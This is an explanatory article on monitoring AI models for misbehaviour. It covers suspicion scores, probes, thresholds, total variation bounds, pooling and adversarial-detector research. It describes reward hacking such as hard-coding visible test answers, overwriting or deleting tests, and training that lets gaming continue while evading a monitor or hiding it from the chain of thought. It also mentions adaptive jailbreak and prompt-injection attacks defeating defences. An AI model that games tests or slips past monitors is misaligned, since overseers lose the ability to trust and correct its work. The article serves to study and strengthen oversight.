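# What a monitor can still detect after a model has been trained to pass it

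## What does it mean for a model to slip past a monitor?

In AI safety, a monitor is a program that checks an AI model's work and gives each piece of it a suspicion score. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that produces text or computer code one small chunk, or token, at a time. AI companies run monitors on their public models to catch people asking for help with cyberattacks, and researchers run them during training to catch models that cheat on their tasks. Monitoring becomes harder when something optimizes against the monitor. If a training process keeps favouring answers with low suspicion scores, or an attacker keeps rewording a request until the score drops, the monitor may eventually stop flagging anything. The bad behaviour may have ended, or it may be continuing in a way that a different threshold or a different monitor could still detect.

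Suppose a language model has to write a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number, and its prompt shows two tests, in which 28 must give 7 and 45 must give 5. An honest answer factorizes the input, while a gamed answer returns 7 if the input is 28 and 5 otherwise. Both pass, but the gamed code fails a third test, hidden from the model, in which 1,001 must give 13. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built a training environment on this pattern. The model earns its reward by passing two visible tests, and a third, hidden test exposes code that works only for those two. Earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Coding models can also do this more crudely. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating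 Reward Hacking During RL*, study a model that can overwrite the function that runs its tests.

### What a monitor reads

A monitor can read the model's output, which here is the finished code, where the special case for 28 is visible. It can read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, where a remark such as "I only need these two cases to pass" would reveal the cheating. Or it can read activations, the lists of numbers the network computes for each token.

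Most text monitors are language models. The model receives a prompt that describes the task and the misbehaviour to look for, followed by the text, and returns a score. The judge that Wong and colleagues use scores from 0 to 10. Monitors that use activations are usually probes, which are small classifiers. For each token, the simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. It then averages these sums over all the tokens and converts the average to a number from 0 to 1. It learns the weights from labelled examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for cyberattack help. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they explain that probes are attractive because the model computes its activations anyway, so only the probe itself needs extra computation. A probe can also score an answer before the model has finished writing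 it, as Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) do with coding agents in *HACKTRACE*.

The hidden test is a ground-truth check, meaning that it tests behaviour directly and does not rely on any monitor's score. Jiang and colleagues use hidden tests to help label answers as good or bad, and never give the tests to a monitor. Without independent labels, nobody could grade the monitor. In ordinary use there is often no such test to run, which is why people want a monitor.

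### From score to flag

Someone has to pick a threshold to turn scores into decisions. The monitor flags any answer that scores above the threshold, and the operator may then block the answer, send it to a person or to a monitor that uses more compute, or, during training, reduce the reward.

Suppose the coding model writes 1,000 answers. The hidden test and a look at the code show that 100 of them game the visible tests. The monitor flags 125 answers, divided like this:

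| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 gamed answers and 45 of 900 honest ones. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 5%. Over a third of the flags are still false alarms, because honest answers are so much more common. Lowering the threshold for a flag can only add flags, to gamed and honest answers alike, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Wong and colleagues typically set the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on a separate set of examples, then measure recall at that threshold.

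The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if a monitor has ten independent chances to raise a false alarm on a harmless task, a false positive rate of 5% per chance becomes 40% per task.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one gamed and one honest answer (90,000 pairs here) in which the gamed answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. If that happens in 85,500 pairs, the AUROC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC shows whether a score contains information about the behaviour, but not how well the score would work as an alarm. As Gao points out, an operator deploys a score together with a threshold, and a monitor can rank cases well while missing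 most of the bad ones at the false positive rate the operator can accept.

### How the score gets into training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model this way in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarding correct final answers without constraining how the model reasoned. Their algorithm samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) explains that training encourages answers that score above the group's average and suppresses those that score below it. A monitor can be added to this process by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer it flags. Suppose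 that passing the visible tests earns one point, a flag subtracts one point, and the model produces four answers. Honest code that passes earns 1, honest code with a bug earns 0, gamed code that passes but is flagged earns 0, and gamed code that passes and is missed by the monitor earns 1. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the honest pass and the undetected gamed answer more likely by the same amount.

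Training against a monitor penalises flags rather than the behaviour itself, so a model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the behaviour or by keeping it in a form that the monitor scores lower, which is evasion. Evasion can develop without any planning by the model, as long as its answers vary and the reward favours the variants the monitor misses. On hard problems, honest passes are rare, so most of the available reward may come from gaming.

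Besides a penalty per flag, Wong and colleagues try penalties that grow with the monitor's score, and a milder method that drops flagged answers from the training data. Outside reinforcement learning, Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, use a probe in two ways. In one, the probe's scores determine which of several answers the model is trained to prefer. In the other, the score is part of the quantity that training minimizes. This gives much finer guidance than a reward does, because the training algorithm can calculate which changes to the activations would lower the score.

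After such training, researchers can use several kinds of monitor to check the model. They fit a frozen monitor before training and apply it unchanged afterwards. They fit a retrained monitor afresh on data from the trained model. A held-out monitor is one whose scores never influenced the training of the model it checks. A held-out monitor can also be frozen. For example, Wehner and Fritz keep back probes that they fitted on separate data before training, and compare them both with the probes they trained against and with new ones that they fit from scratch at the end. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes probes that the researchers keep updating during training to match the changing model. These probes are not held out, because they are still part of the training signal.

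### Five reasons for a quiet monitor

Suppose a monitor reads the coding model's chain of thought and, after the model is trained, no longer raises flags. Any of five different situations would produce this result.

The model may have stopped gaming its tests. No monitor score can establish this, so the ground-truth check comes first. If the code now returns 13 for 1,001, and does as well on other fresh inputs, the monitor is right to flag nothing. A failed hidden test needs a closer look, since honest code can have bugs. A failed visible test does too, since the model may have tried to cheat and failed. Jiang and colleagues stress this difference between attempting a shortcut and succeeding with it. An agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another has gained nothing, but it did try to cheat, and a count of successful hacks would miss it. If no gamed answers are left, recall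 is zero divided by zero, so a monitor that flags nothing has neither passed nor failed. More often, training might remove many gamed answers and hide some of the rest, so one has to classify each answer, not just the model.

Training can also make a model's behaviour more visible to a monitor without changing it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways that further training can make a chain of thought more useful to a monitor. In "revelation", the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now exposes what it is doing. In "replacement", both the reasoning and the behaviour change. Either would improve the monitor's measured performance, so telling them apart requires checking whether the behaviour changed.

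If the gaming continues after training, gamed answers may score lower than before but still higher than honest ones. Suppose the monitor scores answers from 0 to 10, with a flagging threshold of 5. Before training, gamed answers scored about 8 and honest ones about 1. Afterwards, gamed answers score about 4 and honest ones still about 1. Recall has dropped to zero, but the monitor ranks gamed answers above honest ones as well as it did before. Recognizing this requires the frozen monitor's raw scores, not just a log of its flags, and labels from the ground-truth check. Together they would show an AUROC well above 0.5 and a recall near zero. Lowering the threshold to 3 would restore the detections, but it would also flag any honest answers that score between 3 and 5.

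In a worse case the ranking has gone as well. Gamed and honest answers both score about 1, although the same chain of thought would still give the gamed ones away to another reader. The test is to keep the material and change the monitor: fit a new one on the trained model's reasoning, with labels from the ground-truth check, or hand the text to a different language model. If either ranks fresh answers correctly, the evidence was there all along and the original monitor could not use it. (An AUROC far below 0.5 is a special case. A monitor that reliably scores gamed answers *lower* than honest ones still separates them, with the sign reversed.)

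In their information-theory paper, Anwar and colleagues identify two reasons a monitor can fail even with the evidence in front of it. The "information gap" is a failure to work out from the reasoning what the model is about to do, and fitting the monitor to samples from the model narrows it. "Elicitation error" is a failure to recognize the misbehaviour even when given the answer, and a more capable monitor, or one with more time to compute, reduces it. A frozen probe has a simpler weakness because it draws a fixed boundary through the space of activations. If training moves the activations of gamed answers across that boundary, the score falls, even though a new boundary might separate gamed answers from honest ones as cleanly as before.

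The evidence may also be missing from the chain of thought but survive elsewhere. For example, the reasoning might explain prime factorization correctly, as an honest answer might, while the code contains the special case for 28. Nobody could identify the gamed answers from the reasoning alone, but a monitor that reads the code could, and a probe on the activations might. We can recognize this case when monitors that read the chain of thought fail and those that read other material succeed.

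A monitor's failure has to be measured against a baseline, because some problems tempt a model to cheat more than others, and a monitor can beat guessing by learning which problems those are. Anwar and colleagues therefore define a prompt-only monitor, which sees the task but nothing the model wrote. If the model's reasoning doesn't help any monitor beat this baseline, it has contributed nothing to detection. Jiang and colleagues deal with the same difficulty by comparing gamed and honest answers to the same problem. Even with these controls, repeated failures show only that the monitors tested found no trace of cheating in the chain of thought, while a single success proves that a trace remains.

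Last, there may be no accessible evidence left. The code still fails on 1,001, but no available monitor does better than the prompt-only baseline on any available material. The output still contains the fault, as it always does when the code is what fails, but the fault may be too subtle to spot without running the code. For example, a function may look general but work only on numbers much like the visible ones. With other behaviours, the output may offer less evidence. Wehner and Fritz give the example of honesty, where it is very hard to judge from the answer alone whether the model is being truthful.

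Gao argues that the limit depends on the reader. A given network's activations depend only on the text it has processed, so an ideal reader with all of that text and unlimited computing power would gain nothing from seeing the activations. Real probes can still be useful because real readers have limited data and computing power. A finding of "nothing accessible" therefore applies only to the monitors people have tried, and a better one could overturn it. While that finding stands, only the ground-truth check reveals the gaming. Without such a check, people can't distinguish a model that still cheats from one that has stopped.

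## How is the remaining signal measured?

When a monitor fails, a better one might still succeed. Testing more monitors can't rule this out, because there is always another to try. Statisticians can instead use a single number that bounds how well any possible monitor of the same material can perform.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here one distribution describes the bad cases and the other the harmless ones. Suppose a monitor can see only how many special cases a piece of code contains, and that gamed and honest answers divide like this:

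| Special cases in the code | Gamed answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 70% |
| One | 30% | 25% |
| Two or more | 50% | 5% |

TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, taken row by row. The differences here are 50, 5 and 45 percentage points, so TV is 0.5. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

TV also has an equivalent definition that connects it to monitors. Choose any group of possible cases, and compare the share of bad cases that fall in the group with the share of harmless cases that do. TV is the largest gap that any choice of group can produce. A monitor with a threshold chooses such a group, namely the cases it flags. The share of bad cases in that group is the recall, and the share of harmless cases is the false positive rate. So for every monitor and every threshold:

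recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

In the example, flagging code with at least one special case flags 80% of gamed answers and 30% of honest ones, a gap of 0.5. Requiring at least two special cases reduces the gap to 0.45, but an operator may well prefer that rule because it flags only 5% of honest answers.

The inequality follows from Le Cam's lemma, which Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) applied to distinguishing machine-written text from human writing in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* They note that their result holds for any two distributions, so it also covers gamed and honest code. For example, a monitor can catch 90% of gamed code with 1% false positives only if the TV between gamed and honest code is at least 0.89.

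The inequality also means that any working monitor gives a lower bound on TV. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 80% of gamed answers and 5% of honest ones, so the TV of its material must be at least 0.75, ignoring sampling error. A monitor that fails doesn't give an upper bound.

### The limit on AUROC

AUROC has a matching limit. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Recall can never exceed 1 or the false positive rate plus TV, so the curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV, climbs to 1 at a false positive rate of 1 − TV, and then runs flat.

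The area under the sloping part is its width, 1 − TV, times its average height, (1 + TV)/2. That comes to 1/2 − TV²/2. The flat part has width TV and height 1, which adds TV. Hence:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, no monitor can do better than an AUROC of 0.68. With a TV of 0.5 the limit is 0.875.

The best possible detector does not always reach this limit, although *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) says it does. The best detector ranks cases by their likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common a case is among bad outputs than among harmless ones. In the special-case example, that ranking puts "two or more" first, then "one", then "none", and its AUROC is 0.805, below the limit of 0.875. The best detector's curve is only guaranteed to touch the limiting line at one threshold and can fall below it everywhere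 else. Sadasivan and colleagues show that some pairs of distributions do reach the limit, so tightening the formula requires knowing more about the distributions than their TV.

### Processing cannot add signal

A monitor turns a long transcript into one score, and this can't make bad and harmless cases more different than they were in the transcripts. Any set of scores corresponds to the set of transcripts that receive those scores. Both sets contain the same share of the bad cases and the same share of the harmless ones, so any gap between the scores was already there between the transcripts. Random choices inside the monitor don't help, because they only average over gaps that are each at most TV. Statisticians call this the data processing inequality. Gao's point that an ideal reader of the text would gain nothing from the activations is an instance of it.

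Summarizing a chain of thought or asking a second model for its opinion can therefore make a signal easier to use, but it can't create one. A monitor can gain signal from new material, such as the model's activations. In one experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model learned to give false verdicts on logic problems, but a probe fitted before training could still detect the truth from the model's activations.

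Nobody can compute the TV of real transcripts directly, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues instead sorted all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and compared the resulting label sequences. Their estimated distance between human writing and the output of GPT-2, an early language model, was smaller for larger versions of the model. Grouping tokens can hide some of the true distance. By the data processing inequality it can't add to it, although sampling error can still inflate the estimate.

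TV can also overstate the signal a monitor can use, because it counts every difference between the two distributions. No practical computation could find some of these differences, and others are irrelevant, such as the wording of the problems on which a model is most likely to cheat.

Training can lower TV by making bad cases more like harmless ones. It can also leave TV high but change the bad cases so that a frozen monitor misses more of them, so a fall in that monitor's recall doesn't prove that TV has fallen.

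### An example with normal scores

Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless and bad cases each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless cases average 0 and bad cases average some higher number d, so the remaining signal depends only on d. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A threshold of 2.33 leaves 1% of harmless scores above it, and recall at that threshold is Φ(d − 2.33). The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, and AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

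Suppose d is 3.97 before training. Training then lowers the scores of bad cases until d is 0.9, but does not change the scores of harmless cases.

| Separation | TV | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.97 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | 95% | above 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 8% | 35% |

An operator who watches only the flags sees recall fall from 95% to 8%. Yet a bad case still scores higher than a harmless one in roughly three out of four pairs. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% increases recall to about 35%, which still misses most bad cases. The general limits are rather loose for these scores, since with a TV of 0.35, AUROC could be as high as 0.79 and recall at 1% false positives could be 36% rather than 8%.

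### Why AUROC and recall disagree

AUROC averages over all false positive rates, while an operator typically works at a very low one. Two monitors can therefore have the same AUROC and be of very different use. Compare the weakened monitor with two invented ones that have an AUROC of 0.74 as well:

| Monitor | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Normal scores, separation 0.9 | 8% | 35% |
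| Recognizes 48% of bad cases with certainty, guesses on everything else | 48% | 53% |
| Clears 48% of harmless cases with certainty, guesses on everything else | 2% | 19% |

The monitor that recognizes bad cases makes a good alarm, while the one that clears harmless cases is nearly useless for that purpose but could halve a human reviewer's work.

This problem is well known in membership inference, the task of guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) examine a simple method that guesses "yes" when the model makes only a small error on the example. It is right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but its recall is zero at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it does no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. The method is good at recognizing examples that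 were *not* in the training data. Carlini and colleagues contrast it with a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses about the rest. That attack's AUROC is barely above 0.5, but it seriously violates the privacy of the people it identifies.

*ImpMIA* (2025) reports a similar case on a standard set of small images, where two attacks both have an AUROC of about 0.81 but one fails when false positives must be rare. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, together with the full curve on a logarithmic scale. Measuring such low rates requires many harmless test cases. Among 1,000 harmless cases, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag one on average, so a test of that size can't distinguish 0.1% from 0.2% with any confidence.

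The acceptable false positive rate depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 outputs, the strong monitor, with 95% recall and 1% false positives, flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. With the weakened monitor, which flags 8 of the bad outputs, fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Training that removes most of the bad behaviour lowers the base rate, so each remaining flag is less likely to be correct even if the monitor works as before.

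### Pooling many outputs

A signal too weak to classify a single output may still be usable when scores are averaged over a thousand outputs. If the scores are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the average of n scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The gap d between the two groups' mean scores stays the same, so the separation in standard deviations grows from d to d√n.

If a model's outputs are either all bad or all harmless, averaging the weakened monitor's scores over 25 of them raises the separation from 0.9 to 4.5 and recall at 1% false positives from 8% to just over 98%. Twenty outputs would be enough to recover the original 95%. The false positive rate now applies to batches, so one harmless batch in a hundred raises an alarm.

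Chakraborty and colleagues argued against pessimism about detecting machine-written text. If the distributions of human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between batches of independent samples rises towards 1 as the batches grow, and the remaining gap shrinks exponentially. They calculate that detection needs on the order of 1/TV² samples. That is right for overlapping bell curves, but fewer samples are needed when some outputs contain distinctive evidence. If one bad output in a hundred contains something that never occurs in harmless ones, TV is only 0.01, but about 300 bad outputs give a 95% chance of seeing it.

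In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when the classifier was given two passages from the same kind of source instead of one. Averaging two independent normal scores would have raised it to only 0.81, so the paired classifier had probably also learned something that the single-passage one had not.

Most models don't misbehave in every output, which makes detection require many more outputs. If exactly one output in ten is bad, the average score rises by 0.09 instead of 0.9. The number of outputs needed is inversely proportional to the square of that rise, so it is a hundred times larger. Reaching 95% recall at 1% false positives takes roughly 1,950 outputs, of which 195 are bad. If each output instead has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, the number of bad outputs varies, and the total needed is about 2,000. A likelihood ratio that accounts for the mix of good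 and bad outputs gives extra weight to high scores and needs fewer outputs than averaging, but still more than a thousand.

The closest precedent is steganalysis, the attempt to detect messages hidden in innocent-looking files such as photographs. Ker (2006), in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, asked how to combine weak evidence from many files when only some of them may contain hidden data. He tested several ways of pooling on random selections from 14,000 photographs. When the hidden data took up 0.1% of the total capacity, 100 pictures gave no useful evidence and 1,000 gave unreliable evidence, but with larger batches, reliability rose quickly. Averaging was generally the best method for the batch sizes he tried, though the likelihood ratio seemed likely to do better in larger ones. A pooled alarm can indicate that a batch contains something bad, but not which items are bad.

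Ker's results led to what he calls the square root law. In the notation of the example, the pooled separation is d times the number of bad outputs, divided by the square root of the number of all outputs. If the number of bad outputs grows faster than that square root, as it does at any constant rate of misbehaviour, a long enough record will almost surely expose them. If it grows more slowly, no detector can be reliable, however long the record. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a short proof for independent pixels. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) had already tested four detection methods on files of different sizes, and all four followed the law closely.

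### What pooling assumes

These calculations rest on assumptions that may not hold for a real monitor, most importantly that the scores are independent. Outputs from one model may share a prompt template, a topic or a style, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If any two scores have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of an average of 25 is (1 + 24 × 0.1)/25, and the 25 outputs carry only as much evidence as about 7 independent ones. Recall at 1% false positives then drops from 98% to about 55%. Adding more outputs raises recall only to about 70%, because even an unlimited number carries only as much evidence as 10 independent ones.

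Correlation does less harm when it fades with distance. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to text divided into separate topics, with dependence only within each topic. This requires more samples, but still a finite number. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proves the square root law for files in which each element depends on the one before it. For a language model, the harm therefore depends on whether its scores drift independently over a long record or something common shifts them all together.

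Pooling also assumes that the operator knows how harmless outputs score. A small error in that baseline accumulates along with the evidence. Suppose harmless scores average 0.09 rather than the assumed 0. For one output, the false positive rate barely changes. For a batch of 25 it triples, to 3%. For a batch of 1,950 it reaches 95%, because the error is as large as the shift the test is designed to detect. Ker found the same problem with real photographs. His detector had almost no bias on his main collection, but on some other kinds of photograph its bias was large enough to cause a great many false alarms in every pooled method. Calibrating on the right kind of photograph removed the problem.

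The right baseline for a monitor is a set of harmless outputs from the model after training, on the tasks it now performs. A baseline from before training is risky because training may also have changed how honest answers score.

Finally, the example assumes thin tails, meaning that extreme scores are very rare. The scores from Ker's detector had tails so much heavier than a normal curve's that the usual formula for the error of an average didn't apply. Averaging still worked, but false positives fell much more slowly as the batch grew.

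### Comparing a trained model with a control

TV, AUROC and recall are all calculated from cases already labelled as bad or harmless. Some experiments instead test whether a monitor can detect the behaviour that a particular change *caused*. Researchers measure this with g-mean², a score that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compare pairs of models that start out identical. They train one with a flawed reward that favours a hack and the other, the control, with the correct reward. They then give both models the same problems. A monitor reads each chain of thought and judges whether the model is pursuing something other than its stated task.

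The control sometimes produces hacked answers as well, for instance code that fails a test by honest mistake. Suppose the trained model's answers count as hacks 60% of the time and the control's 15%. Then only 45 of every 60 hacks, or 75%, are attributable to the flawed reward. If the monitor flags 30% of the trained model's hacks, g-mean² credits it with a corrected recall of 30/75, or 40%, with a cap at 100%. The formula then multiplies this by a penalty for false alarms:

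g-mean² = corrected recall × √(A × B)

A is the share of the trained model's non-hacked answers that the monitor doesn't flag, and B is the share of all the control's answers that it doesn't flag. If A is 95% and B is 99%, the score is 0.39.

A and B are kept separate because, according to *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a large number of easy harmless cases from the control could otherwise obscure a monitor's failures on difficult ones. However, this may leave very few cases for calculating A. In one of that paper's settings, the model changed its behaviour about 99% of the time, which left only 15 harmless cases, so a single false alarm would move A by almost 7 percentage points.

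The corrected recall can also overstate the monitor's performance, because it assumes that as many of the monitor's hits as possible fall on hacks that the change caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that it is only an upper bound on recall for those hacks, and they add a lower bound. In the example, the monitor flags 30 of every 100 hacks by the trained model, and at least 75 of the 100 are due to the flawed reward. If all 30 flags fall among those 75, recall is 40%. If 25 of the flags fall on the other 25 hacks, only 5 of the 75 are flagged, and recall is under 7%. The data can't distinguish between these cases. The two bounds are sure to meet if the control never shows the behaviour. Otherwise, a gap can remain however many answers the researchers collect.

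Fu and colleagues derived their bounds for a cue in one model's prompt, but the same counting works for two models on the same problems. The conclusion of an experiment can depend on which bound is used. In one of their tests, training a model to reason more openly raised the score based on the upper bound by about 12 points and lowered the score based on the lower bound by about 6.

Yan and Hewitt also report a second version of g-mean², which rewards the monitor for recognizing which of the two models wrote a chain of thought, whether or not the answer was a hack. The two versions score a monitor differently when a model plans to hack and fails. If the model says in its reasoning that it will write deliberately faulty code, and the code then fails *every* test, the coding task doesn't count the answer as a hack. The original g-mean² penalizes the monitor for flagging that answer, while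 the second version rewards the monitor for it.

Both versions run from 0 to 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes for the original. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores higher. It has a recall of 50% and leaves 50% of harmless cases unflagged, which gives 0.25 if the control never hacks. If half of the trained model's hacks are attributable to the flawed reward, the correction doubles the recall, and the same monitor scores 0.5 on the original version.

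Yan and Hewitt found average scores of 0.13 on the original version and 0.17 on the second. Both are lower than a coin flip would score, but the chains of thought may still have contained signal. A monitor that catches 18% of hacks and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.18, but its results put a lower bound of 0.18 on TV, whereas a coin flip gives a lower bound of 0.

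## What did research on adversarial examples find about detectors under attack?

An attacker who knows about a detector can replace the bad cases it was tested on with others designed to score low. Researchers in image recognition have studied this problem for more than a decade through adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. An altered photograph of a truck might look unchanged to a person while the network labels it a frog.

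In the 2010s, researchers proposed many ways to make networks classify altered images correctly, and most of them failed. Some researchers then turned to detection, which looked easier because a detector only has to notice the alteration and reject the image rather than classify it. They hoped that alterations would leave a signature, such as unusual statistics in the pixels or in the network's activations. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and found that these signatures were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

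### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a detector that works against alterations up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that works against alterations half as large, given enough computing time. This is a theoretical reason to doubt that detecting altered inputs is much easier than classifying them correctly.

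The size of an alteration is the distance between the original image and the altered one. The proof holds for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which says that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly.

Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. The detector is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, because otherwise a detector could count as robust by rejecting every image. An ordinary classifier can't reject, so to be robust it must label every version within ε correctly.

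The classifier takes an image z that someone may have altered and runs the detector on it. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that image. If there is no such image, the classifier guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to make z. If the detector labels z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search for an accepted image within ε/2 of z will succeed, because x is within that distance and the detector accepts x. The search may find another image w first, but w is within ε/2 of z and z is within ε/2 of x, so w is within ε of x. Since the detector accepted w, its label for w must also be correct. The new classifier is therefore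 robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector was robust at ε.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. It takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message.

He also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any neighbour within ε/2. It may reject too many unaltered images. Detection and classification are equally hard, apart from the factor of two and the computing time.

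The construction takes an enormous amount of computing time because it has to search for an image that the detector accepts. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. If each number can change by up to 4 in either direction, there are about 10^2931 images to search. When the detector is a neural network, no practical method is guaranteed to find one it accepts.

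The construction does preserve sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error rate. It uses the finished detector unchanged and does all its extra work when a new image arrives, so it needs no more training data. Lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. Tramèr points out that training on altered images can already achieve perfect accuracy on altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, but accuracy on new images remains a problem that nobody knows how to solve with computing time alone. He therefore argues that a slow classifier with record robustness should surprise us about as much as a fast one.

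### What 14 published detectors had implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. He compared each detector's claimed accuracy at distance ε with that of the best classifier he knew of at ε/2. In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. Three of the claims give an idea of the gap (distances here are straight-line distances between the lists of pixel values):

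| Images | ε | Detector's claimed accuracy at ε | Best classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |

The claim about handwritten digits is especially doubtful. A distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could change one digit into another.

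The 56% in the last row is a minimum, calculated by subtracting the rate of every kind of failure from 100%. The detector had a false positive rate of 20%, missed up to 19% of altered images and misclassified 5% of ordinary ones. Tramèr could not do this calculation for papers that reported only an AUROC.

The tests behind the 12 claims were probably too weak, since most used only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors. It is still possible that the claims were true and amounted to an unnoticed breakthrough in classification. Detectors with mathematically guaranteed accuracy fit the theorem much better. One guaranteed 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 of the full scale in each number, and the best comparable classifier guaranteed 39% against changes up to half that size.

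The theorem concerns the worst small alteration an opponent could choose, so it doesn't show that misbehaviour is hard to detect in a model that training has changed. For example, code that returns 7 for 28 and 5 otherwise differs from an honest factorization program by more than a few characters, and there may be no honest answer close to it. Even for images, the proof fails when the usual measure of an alteration's size violates the triangle inequality, as it does for a patch stuck onto part of a picture.

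Tramèr's definition of success also favors detectors. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) points out that it doesn't penalize a detector for rejecting even the tiniest alteration. In practice, rejecting an image because of a little harmless noise is a false alarm.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

A detector can score well against a fixed attack by recognizing patterns typical of the images it produces, because an attacker who ignores the detector has no reason to avoid those patterns. An attacker who knows the detector can use an adaptive attack, which produces images designed to avoid whatever the detector measures, and the detector may miss them.

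Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with different amounts of knowledge about them. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew exactly how it worked succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger. Five of the ten detectors gave no additional protection against a fully informed attacker, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

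Evaluations of language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which plant instructions in material that the model reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them. At least half of the 12 defences change the model or its instructions rather than scoring anything, so this is evidence about safeguards in general, not specifically about monitors.

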